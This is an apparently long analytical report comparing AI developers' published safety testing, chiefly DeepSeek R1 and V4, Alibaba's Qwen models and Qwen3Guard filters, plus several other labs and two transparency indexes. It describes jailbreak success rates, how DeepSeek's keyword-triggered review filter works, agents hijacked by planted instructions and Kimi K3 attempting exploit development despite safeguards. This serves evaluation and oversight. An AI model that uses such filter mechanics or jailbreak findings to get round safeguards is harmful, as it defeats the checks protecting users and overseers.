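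The safety report in the paper's supplement (2025) covers four kinds of test. DeepSeek used six public benchmarks on subjects such as self-harm, fraud, social bias and unnecessary refusals. It also wrote 1,120 questions, 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 topics, from gambling to academic ethics. It then translated the questions into 50 languages, but translated only a sample into the less common ones. Finally, it combined the original questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

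For the tests it wrote itself, DeepSeek had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort each answer into one of three classes. A "safe" answer engages with the question and warns about the risks, an "unsafe" answer breaks ethical or safety standards, and a "rejection" declines to answer. DeepSeek prefers safe answers to rejections because safe answers give the user some information. It checked a sample of the labels against human judgements and found more than 95% agreement.

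The safety report includes no tests of R1's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, of lying or sycophancy, or of agents. Leaving out agent tests is reasonable because R1 couldn't use tools, but the lack of dangerous-capability tests is harder to defend. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable, but they give no figure for the increase.

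### The filter around R1

DeepSeek reports many of its results twice, once for the model alone and once with a "risk control system", the filter on DeepSeek's own website and app. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to V3 with a list of eleven safety standards. V3 identifies any standards the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

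So R1's safety as a product depended partly on V3, the model that reviewed its answers. If DeepSeek later replaced that version of V3, the filtered results might no longer hold, even if R1 stayed the same.

People who download R1 don't get the filter, so the results for the model alone are the relevant ones for their copies. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar filter. It prints the full review prompt in the supplement but doesn't print the keyword list with it.

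The table shows the main figures. Higher is better for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and lower is better for unsafe answers.

| Model | HarmBench score | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreak | Rejections with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 35.0% | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 89.3% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 67.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
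| V3 with filter | 96.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7% | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

### What the R1 results support

The jailbreak result is the most alarming. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the questions that included a jailbreak, more than twice V3's rate. The two models share a base model, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did to them afterwards. Someone who had tested only V3 would have greatly underestimated how often R1 gives unsafe answers to these questions.

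With the filter, the rate fell to 4.3%, lower than for any of the other companies' models. This was almost entirely because R1 with the filter rejected 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. Only about 8% got an answer that was both informative and safe.

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1 alone has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable with GPT-4o. This is fair for ordinary questions, where R1 and GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 25.2% and 22.0% of the time, but not for jailbreaks, where R1's rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's. They say in the main paper that jailbreaks can work on R1, but report how often only in the supplement.

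DeepSeek attributes the jailbreak problem partly to openness, since people who run a model locally have no filter. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is also open-weight, and its rate of 29.7% was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, so R1's weakness was much more specific to R1 than DeepSeek's explanation suggests.

DeepSeek's claim that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour holds only for the filtered product. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, a lower rate than any of the other companies' models. Without the filter, it gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate in the comparison.

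DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score mainly to copyright questions. For example, the model supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when it should have refused. Many people would consider this a much smaller problem than help with violence. But copyright is only one of the benchmark's four parts, so it probably can't explain a 65% failure rate unless DeepSeek's version of the test had an unusually large share of copyright questions. The supplement doesn't include a breakdown that would show whether it did.

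R1's visible reasoning also lowered its safety score. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and kept only the final answer, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. R1 must often have written something harmful while working towards an acceptable answer. A developer who shows users the reasoning therefore offers a less safe product than one who hides it, even if the model is the same.

The averages over the six public benchmarks are less informative. DeepSeek reports an average of 85.9% for R1 without the filter and 95.0% with it, slightly above Claude's 94.6%. HarmBench accounts for the whole increase, because it is the only one of the six where DeepSeek reports different scores with and without the filter. DeepSeek also counts any question that a filter blocks as a safe response, so these scores don't measure how often the filter blocks legitimate questions. On DeepSeek's own questions,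 the filter raised R1's rejection rate from 5.6% to 27.3%.

The test in 50 languages is broader than anything in the Grok cards, and R1 did not do very badly in any of them. R1 averaged 74.2% on its own, about the same as GPT-4o, and 85.9% with the filter. But DeepSeek awards five points for a safe answer and four for a rejection, so a system that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 alone. The filter could therefore raise the score considerably just by refusing more questions.

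### R1-Zero and the distilled models

The safety report has no results for R1-Zero, which probably needed testing more than R1 did. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and the right format, and didn't try to teach it what to refuse. R1's training included a later stage of reinforcement learning meant to make it more helpful and harmless. DeepSeek released the weights of both models, but R1's results can't show how safe R1-Zero is.

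DeepSeek's safety tables also omit the distilled models, although the supplement compares their reasoning scores. The tables include only V3, R1 and other companies' models. The January abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* lists six distilled models, with 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They can run on much cheaper hardware than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so many developers could use them without running R1.

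Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections. This warning applies to DeepSeek's own distilled models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama, public models from other companies. Testing each small model before and after distillation would have shown whether its original protections survived. Outside researchers have since tested some of the distilled models, but DeepSeek already had the original models, the training data and a set of 1,120 questions it could have used for the comparison.

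The safety report doesn't contain a claim that R1's results extend to R1-Zero or the distilled models, so their assessment isn't inherited either.

### V4's technical report

V4 comes in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Each has three reasoning modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. The technical report is 58 pages long, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

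Claims that the report omits safety are correct with regard to testing. Its table of contents lists no section on safety, and its evaluation chapters and appendix contain no results for refusals, jailbreaks, misuse or dangerous capabilities. The conclusion's discussion of limitations and future work covers the architecture's complexity, unexplained training instability and plans for images, but not safety.

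DeepSeek left the tests out, though it gave space and effort to other evaluations. It compared V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 6,000 Chinese writing prompts and reported separate results for speeches, song lyrics and fan fiction. It also had people grade 30 office tasks and asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model.

The report also gives capability scores for both model sizes in all three modes, six combinations in total. On HLE, a very hard exam, V4-Flash scored 8.1% in Non-think mode and 34.8% in Think Max. With a table of refusal rates for the same six combinations, customers could have seen which was safest.

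R1's results can't fill the gap because DeepSeek changed almost everything between R1 and V4. V4 has a different architecture, a larger training corpus and a new final stage of training. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained one model to imitate more than ten of them. How V4 handles a harmful request would depend on whether any of the experts learned to refuse it, and DeepSeek doesn't mention one that did in its account of this training.

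DeepSeek also stores a large part of V4's parameters in 4-bit form, a level of compression that greatly reduced one model's safety score in the experiment described earlier. V4 may be less affected because DeepSeek trained it to work with the compressed parameters. Safety tests would show whether that training prevented a similar drop.

### V4's "Technical Documentation"

The second document, from DeepSeek (2026), is on the company's transparency site. It is titled "Technical Documentation", but the text describes it as a model card. It covers both V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The table lists all its fields.

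| Field | DeepSeek's entry |
|---|---|
| Provider, name and release date | DeepSeek AI; V4, including Pro and Flash; 24 April 2026 |
| Model dependencies | N/A |
| Architecture | Short summary of the main innovations |
| Modalities | Text, with three reasoning modes |
| Context length | 1 million tokens |
| Total size | Pro 1.6 trillion parameters, Flash 285 billion |
| Distribution channels | Open repositories and an API |
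| Licence | MIT licence for the weights and code |
| Acceptable use policy | Terms of service for the API; MIT licence for downloads |
| Intended uses | Everyday use, such as answering questions and general agent tasks |
| Technical means for integration | Links to the API guide and the download pages |
| Required hardware and software | N/A for the API; download page for the weights |
| Training data | Public and licensed data, with a small part of later training possibly based on user input |

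None of these fields covers safety tests, known risks or limitations, and DeepSeek doesn't add that information. The fields resemble those in the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models, which may explain why DeepSeek chose them. The card is useful for identifying the model and its licence, but not for judging how the model behaves.

The entry on acceptable use lists the MIT licence as the policy for downloads, but that licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so downloads effectively have no acceptable use policy. API customers do have to follow terms of service.

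(The card also gives an "updated" date of 24 April and a "publication" date of 27 April, so one of the two is probably wrong.)

Some of the text in the V4 card is older than V4. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index by Wan and colleagues, gave DeepSeek a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The report quoted sentences about public and licensed data that also appear in the V4 card. The description may still be accurate, but it isn't specific to V4.

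### What happened when DeepSeek updated V4

DeepSeek called the April models previews and replaced both within four months. It kept the names V4-Flash and V4-Pro but added a date, which is much clearer than changing a model silently. NVIDIA, which offers the models through its own service, has a page for each update.

The updates were substantial. The scores below come from NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Higher scores mean greater capability.

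| Test | Flash preview | Flash-0731 | Pro preview | Pro-0813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (exploiting software flaws) | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using tools) | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |

CyberGym is the most important row for safety because it measures a skill that attackers can use, but NVIDIA lists it as one more capability benchmark. V4-Flash's score nearly doubled. Meta raised its estimate of Muse Spark's hacking risk after a much smaller rise on the same test. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because their test set-ups may differ, but a jump this large is a good reason for a new safety assessment.

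Part of the improvement might come from the software around the model. The notes for both updates describe a new agent framework called DeepSeek Harness, and it's unclear whether DeepSeek also used it to test the previews. The framework is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Pro-0813 also scored higher than the preview on HLE without tools, 42.7 against 37.7.

The newer Flash also beat the older Pro on all four tests. Within each pair of releases, the smaller model was less capable at hacking, as a customer might expect, but by the end of July V4-Flash was much better at exploiting software flaws than the April flagship had been. An assessment of the largest model therefore sets an upper limit on the smaller ones only until the developer updates them.

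NVIDIA's page for V4-Pro-0813 still cites the April technical report for V4, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) also cited for the preview. That report describes a model that scored about 31 points lower on CyberGym. The reasoning modes have also changed, from Non-think, Think High and Think Max in the April documents to low, high and max effort in NVIDIA's pages for both updates. A test of the preview in Non-think mode may not match any setting of the newer models.

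Neither of NVIDIA's pages for the updates contains safety results. NVIDIA advises developers to check that the model meets their industry's requirements and makes users responsible for adding safeguards. Both pages link to DeepSeek's own model cards, but it is unconfirmed whether those include new safety results. If they don't, the updates can't inherit an assessment from the April documents, which contain no safety results either.

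V4.1-Flash does have its own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September. A separate report is needed because the model's network differs from V4-Flash's, with 40 layers instead of 43 and a new division into an encoder and a decoder. DeepSeek promotes the model as a cheaper way to run agents on long tasks at scale, which makes resistance to planted instructions especially important. It is unconfirmed whether the report covers this or any other safety test.

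## What does Alibaba publish across Qwen's sizes and specialised models?

Alibaba's only confirmed safety scores for a Qwen chat model date from 2024 and cover one size, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2. When the company launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026, it announced the conclusions of its internal tests for dangerous capabilities but not the scores. It has also published extensive tests of Qwen3Guard, a separate set of filter models, and readers could easily mistake those results for evidence about Qwen itself.

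### The range of Qwen models

Alibaba builds both dense Qwen models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which have many more parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Alibaba usually includes the total and active parameter counts in a mixture-of-experts model's name. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, described in The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

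Alibaba's Qwen3 generation, from 2025, includes dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion. Ability varies widely across these sizes but does not rise evenly with them. On one task in *BeDiscovER* (2025), which tests whether models understand how parts of a text relate, the smallest model scored 22.6 and the 32-billion model scored 43.2, only 0.1 points more than the 14-billion model.

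Alibaba adds specialised models to each generation. Instant Consumer Technology Team's *Inside Qwen's Midnight Release* describes six announcements on one night in September 2025: Qwen3Guard, a travel planner, a live translator, upgraded coding models, a vision model and the flagship Qwen3-Max. Another model, Qwen3-Omni, also handles audio.

Customers use the Max and Plus models mainly through Alibaba's own services. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba had kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025. It then made a partial exception for Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable weights handle only text and lack the million-token context window, the amount of material the model can consider at once. The hosted model has that window and also accepts images. A test with harmful instructions hidden in images would therefore apply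 to the hosted Qwen3.8-Max but not to the download of the same name.

Version numbers can mislead too. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August with the design it planned for the next generation. The version number it shares with Qwen3.8-27B is therefore weak evidence that the two models behave alike.

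What seems to be the same model may also have different names in its hosted and downloadable versions. *PGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters, treats "Qwen3.5-Flash" as another name for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, though the hosted version may come with its own instructions and filters.

### Safety scores in the technical reports

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has a short section on safety. Alibaba's researchers collected prompts likely to get past a model's refusals, on topics including illegal behaviour, fraud and pornography, and measured how often each model gave a harmful response. For illegal behaviour, the rate was 0% for both Qwen2-72B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4, and 6.87% for Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight competitor.

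The researchers conclude that their model did better than GPT-4. The two tied on illegal behaviour, so any advantage must come from the other topics. The researchers also acknowledge their model still has "much room" to improve, especially on pornography, which they say even people find hard to classify.

The table covers only the 72-billion-parameter model, so the report doesn't show how refusals varied with size. Alibaba could have included at least one smaller model, since the same report gives separate figures for the 7-billion-parameter model in its check for benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data. The omission matters because smaller models may need more safety training, as Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model did.

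The test covers several languages, but the table combines their results, so the average could hide a weakness in one language. The researchers also count a refusal as a safe response but give no rate for refusals of legitimate requests.

It is unclear whether Alibaba kept this test in its later reports. Results for the main Qwen3 family would most likely appear in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), and those for the vision and audio models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* by Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* by Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025). The safety content of all three reports is unconfirmed, and so are the tests that Yang and colleagues ran on each model size.

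Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report, cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models. This gives some reason to expect gaps in Alibaba's safety reporting, but the figure covers several developers together and doesn't show what any particular Qwen report contains.

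The Decoder reproduces the launch benchmarks for Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. They fall into nine groups, which include knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an agent, but not safety. The model scored 86.7 on TAU2, a test of agents, just behind GPT-5.2's 87.1. These benchmarks could show a customer that Qwen3.5 was a capable agent, but not how often a planted instruction would hijack it. Alibaba may have published safety results elsewhere.

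### A sample of five models

The table covers one model of each main kind. The relevant sources are the weights page, the technical report, the launch announcement and Alibaba Cloud's documentation. "Unresolved" means the same as in the DeepSeek table.

| Kind | Model | What Alibaba is known to have published | Level of coverage, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Weights, including a compressed version | Unresolved, 4 December 2026 |
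| Flagship | Qwen4-Max | Launch announcement with conclusions from internal safety tests; cloud documentation on settings and prices | No published assessment found, at launch in November 2026 |
| Coding | Qwen3-Coder | Launch announcement | Unresolved, December 2026 |
| Multimodal | Qwen3-VL | Technical report | Unresolved, December 2026 |
| Hosted only | Qwen3.7-Max | Launch announcement with a general claim about controls on agents | Unresolved, December 2026 |

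The entry for Qwen4-Max is based on news coverage of the launch and on TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, which reported that Alibaba hadn't yet published a technical report or model card. Alibaba could have published either since then. Qwen4-Max is also available only as a hosted model for now, so the sample uses the older Qwen3.7-Max for the hosted-only category.

Zawya's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full-Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* carries Alibaba's May 2026 announcement of Qwen3.7-Max. The company said the model could work on its own for up to 35 hours and make over 1,000 tool calls. It also claimed that "built-in safety governance" in its cloud platform ensures that agents "always remain within defined boundaries". That claim is about the platform, not the model, and the announcement gives no test results to support it.

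"Always" is a demanding standard for such long tasks. Suppose each tool call had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the agent outside its limits. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real risk could be much lower or higher, but because even a small risk per call can add up, a general assurance can't replace a measured failure rate.

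Qwen4-35B-A3B raises a different problem because people will run it in many ways. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face listed a new 8-bit version on 4 December. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models, offers versions from 1 to 8 bits and recommends starting with a 4-bit one on a device with 24 GB of memory. Unsloth made these versions itself, so if Alibaba tested the original weights, the results wouldn't show how compression had affected the model's safety.

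The guide also lists four reasoning settings: xhigh, high, low and off. Even with reasoning on, the model may answer without it if the task seems simple. A safety score for the "high" setting could therefore combine answers written with and without reasoning. Results would be more informative if they showed which answers included reasoning, since reasoning changed the safety scores of several Grok models, raising some and lowering others.

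### What Qwen3Guard's results measure

Qwen3Guard models classify text for safety instead of chatting with users. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, describes two types, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative type labels a user's message or a model's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. It also identifies the kind of harm, such as violent acts, and indicates whether an answer was a refusal. The streaming type reassesses an answer after each new token, so a product can stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it.

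According to *TRACE* (2026), another safety benchmark, Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard filters on 1.19 million examples of its own, compared with 13,997 for Meta's first Llama Guard filter. Unlike some competing filters, Qwen3Guard doesn't explain its judgements or let users define their own categories of risk.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba tests the filters on messages and answers that already have safety labels, in English, Chinese and other languages. It scores them by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful and recall (R) is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. A filter needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The generative type got the best score on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks.

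The reported averages somewhat overstate the filters' performance. Strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. For each benchmark, Alibaba counts whichever mode scored higher. A developer has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit the next message, and the 4-billion-parameter model's scores differed by more than 20 points between modes on several tests. *PGuard* uses strict mode throughout its own comparison, which is closer to how a product would work.

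None of these scores measures how often a Qwen chat model gives a harmful answer. *PGuard* classes Qwen3Guard as an external guardrail, a separate model that checks the exchange. Its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled texts does not depend on how often the chat model refuses harmful requests.

For example, suppose one chat model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests and another answers 5, and the same filter catches nine in ten of the harmful answers. Users of the first product would see about 4 harmful answers, and users of the second would see fewer than 1. Anyone who ran the models without the filter would get 40 and 5. The filter's score is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to judge which model is safer to download.

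DeepSeek's results for R1 with and without its filter show how large this difference can be. A similar comparison for Qwen would need each model's results alone and with Qwen3Guard in a stated mode.

Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard filter could help produce the missing numbers. *SalamahBench* used its 8-billion-parameter generative version to evaluate Arabic models. Alibaba could use it to label the answers of every Qwen size, in each reasoning mode, and publish the rates. It would need to check a sample by hand, because a filter built on Qwen3 and trained on Alibaba's own labels might share some of the chat models' blind spots.

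### Policies and testing statements

Alibaba's *Model Governance* page sets out six principles for developing AI and lists a "Safety Evaluation Phase" in the life of each model. It doesn't name the tests used or the models tested, and it gives no results. The page is mainly useful as a usage policy for Qwen. It bans uses such as fraud, the exploitation of children and the promotion of violence, and requires a qualified professional to review the output before high-risk decisions in areas such as healthcare and law.

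Alibaba says it enforces these rules with automated checks, human review and user reports, and that it may limit accounts or suspend access. Those measures can work on a hosted service but do little to restrict someone running a downloaded model. The page's detailed list of prohibited uses doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, although a general ban on using Qwen to cause harm would cover them.

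Alibaba gave more specific assurances when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company kept training data that helps a model find and fix software flaws and removed data meant to improve attacks. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Filtering the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. But defence and attack overlap in hacking, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is also part of an attacker's work. A score on the hacking test CyberGym would show how much attacking skill remained after the filtering. No such score from Alibaba has been confirmed.

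It isn't clear exactly what Alibaba concluded. Singh, citing Reuters, reports that internal testing found no evidence of "significant high-risk capabilities". Kiến Thức reports that the tests found no evidence that the model would greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. SANA's *علي بابا تطلق نموذجاً جديداً للذكاء الاصطناعي بتكلفة تشغيل أقل* (2026), an Arabic report from Syria's state news agency, says only that the model lacks capabilities that could cause large-scale cybersecurity risks.

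These may be translations of one statement, but they don't mean the same thing. A model could have a dangerous skill and still give little extra help to an attacker who has other tools, and a finding limited to hacking wouldn't cover biology. The reported statements don't include the names of the dangerous-capability tests or the threshold for "significant", so outsiders can't tell which conclusion the evidence supports.

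ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes Alibaba as saying its own experts found that safety against offensive use had improved significantly. Without a score for either Qwen4-Max or its predecessor, readers can't judge how much safety improved or whether the new level is good enough. SANA reports that no independent team had yet tested the model by simulating attacks.

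A related published figure is Qwen4-Max's score on Last Secure Code Bench, which tests whether a model writes secure code. The model scored 31.8%, up from 22%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement and matters to anyone who uses it for programming. But the score isn't evidence that the model resists misuse, because accidentally writing insecure code is different from helping an attacker exploit it.

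TecAdmin reports that Alibaba measured the launch's capability scores at xhigh effort, the strongest setting, while the API uses high by default. The reported safety conclusions don't include an effort setting or any mention of the preview, which Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026) says opened on 11 November, five days before the final version. If Alibaba ran the safety tests on only one of the two versions, it would need to say which.

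(China also requires companies to register public AI services with the authorities, but no published test results from a Qwen filing have been confirmed.)

The statements about Qwen4-Max matter most for the open models that followed it. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes Qwen as the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. Whether Alibaba also removed the attack data from the training of Qwen4-35B-A3B is unconfirmed. The filtering would be more valuable in that open model than in Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba hosts Qwen4-Max and can monitor its use and cut off users.

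## How do other developers compare, and how common are gaps?

There is no confirmed count of how many AI models have published safety results. The two best-known indexes grade each company largely on one flagship model, and the main surveys of model cards count headings or keywords instead of tests. Even so, the surveys suggest that gaps like those at xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are common. Outside testers have found serious weaknesses in models from Moonshot and NVIDIA, but it is still mostly unclear what safety documentation those two companies and five similar ones have published.

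### Seven more developers

Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi are Chinese companies, Mistral is French, and Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are American. For each company, the table lists a flagship model and a sibling where the names are confirmed. "Unresolved" again marks versions that had no dedicated search, so it isn't evidence that a document is missing. The entries on dangerous-capability tests for Z.ai and Mistral come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that collected evidence for it until 3 June 2026.

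| Developer | Version | Date | Known document | Safety tests reported | Level of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (flagship) | 16 July 2026 | Model card; technical report | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7-code (coding) | By September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (flagship) | February 2026 | Technical report | No details on chemical, biological or hacking risk | Unresolved for other tests |
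| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (later version) | By July 2026 | Release post | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Xiaomi | MiMo family | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (flagship) | 2 December 2025 | Unconfirmed | None mentioned on chemical, biological or hacking risk | Unresolved for other tests |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | By December 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
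| Amazon | Nova Premier (flagship) | By December 2025 | Transparency report sent to Stanford | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Amazon | Smaller Nova models | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Microsoft | Phi and MAI families | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (specialised) | By late 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unresolved |

Moonshot's releases show how quickly safety results can go out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July, so Moonshot would have needed new results about every three months. Moonshot also offers a coding model, K2.7-code. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents on several statistical factors. K2.6 scores 0.50 on one factor and K2.7-code scores 3.22, but on another they score 0.32 and 0.46. Tests of K2.6 might therefore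 predict some of the coding model's behaviour quite well and the rest badly.

Moonshot AI documents its capability tests carefully. Its Kimi K3 model card lists the software used to run each competing model on each coding benchmark and gives the source of the scores Moonshot didn't measure itself. Whether Moonshot reports safety tests as carefully is unconfirmed.

There are outside results for K3, though. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on tests by government agencies, in one of which K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive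 operations, which a capability score alone would not have shown.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of independent tests in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that planted instructions hijacked Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, one of NVIDIA's specialised models, 94.3% of the time, the worst result in the comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3% within 15 attacks.

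"VL" usually means that a model handles images as well as text. The 94.3% doesn't show how the text-only Nemotron models would do, but it is a strong reason for NVIDIA to publish a hijacking score for each of them. NVIDIA has taken part in safety testing by helping Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks.

### Results for each mode, or none at all

None of the seven developers is confirmed to publish separate safety results for every sibling. The nearest well-documented case is Google's testing of two modes of one model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google tested the hacking skills of Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a setting that uses more reasoning, and that the model did significantly worse with Deep Think on. Many customers would have expected the mode with more reasoning to be the more dangerous one.

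Google also changed the model after its last round of safety tests, but it disclosed and described the changes. The test results may no longer hold, but readers can judge whether the changes were likely to matter. They can't do that for the near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast.

On current evidence, Mistral is the most likely of the seven developers to have published no safety results for a whole model family. Six months after Mistral Large 3 came out, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for chemical, biological or hacking risk for the model. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, which gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work. These findings cover only one model and one kind of test, so Mistral may have published refusal scores, or results for a smaller model. Confirming the gap would require a search of Mistral's own pages.

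Z.ai falls between the two. According to the same index, the company ran its final safety evaluations on the version of GLM-5 that it released, but there are no details of those evaluations. Without results, knowing that the versions match isn't useful. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the test of exploiting software flaws, but it presented the score as a measure of capability, not as part of a risk assessment.

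The contrast is more complete among image and video generators. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used generators for tests concerning children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Of the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card. The audit covered only documents, so a developer without a card may still have safeguards, as the paper notes. But when a company like Midjourney, whose main product is an image generator, has no card, customers have no test results from the developer on the most obvious risk.

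### What the two indexes grade

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, and safety testing is only one part of the score. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the third edition, from December 2025, as the latest. According to the article, the score reflects what a company publishes, not how good its model is.

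The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores. The index mostly evaluates companies rather than individual models, although the Risk Assessment area covers tests of one named flagship model.

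The table compares the four companies in the preceding sections with Mistral and Z.ai. Stanford's scores are out of 100. On the Institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Stanford score | Model scored | Institute's overall grade | Risk Assessment | Flagship assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Muse Spark |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | F (0.47) | F | V4 |
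| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | D- (0.87) | F | Qwen 3.5 Max |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 3 | F (0.65) | D- | Grok 4.1 |
| Mistral | 18 | Mistral Medium 3 | F (0.33) | F | Mistral Large 3 |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- (0.88) | F | GLM-5 |

The two indexes disagree most about DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek scores slightly higher than Meta in Stanford's index but far lower in the other. Much of the disagreement arises because the indexes assessed different models. Stanford scored DeepSeek on R1, its best-documented model, and Meta on Llama 4, which had one model card for two sizes. By the time of the second index, Meta had published its long report on Muse Spark, while DeepSeek had released V4 without any safety tests in its main documents.

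xAI's 14 points also predate nearly everything useful that it has published. Stanford scored Grok 3, for which Nolan found no safety results, and xAI's seven cards with test results all cover later models. The score is fair for the model it describes, but it shouldn't be quoted as a judgement on Grok 4.6.

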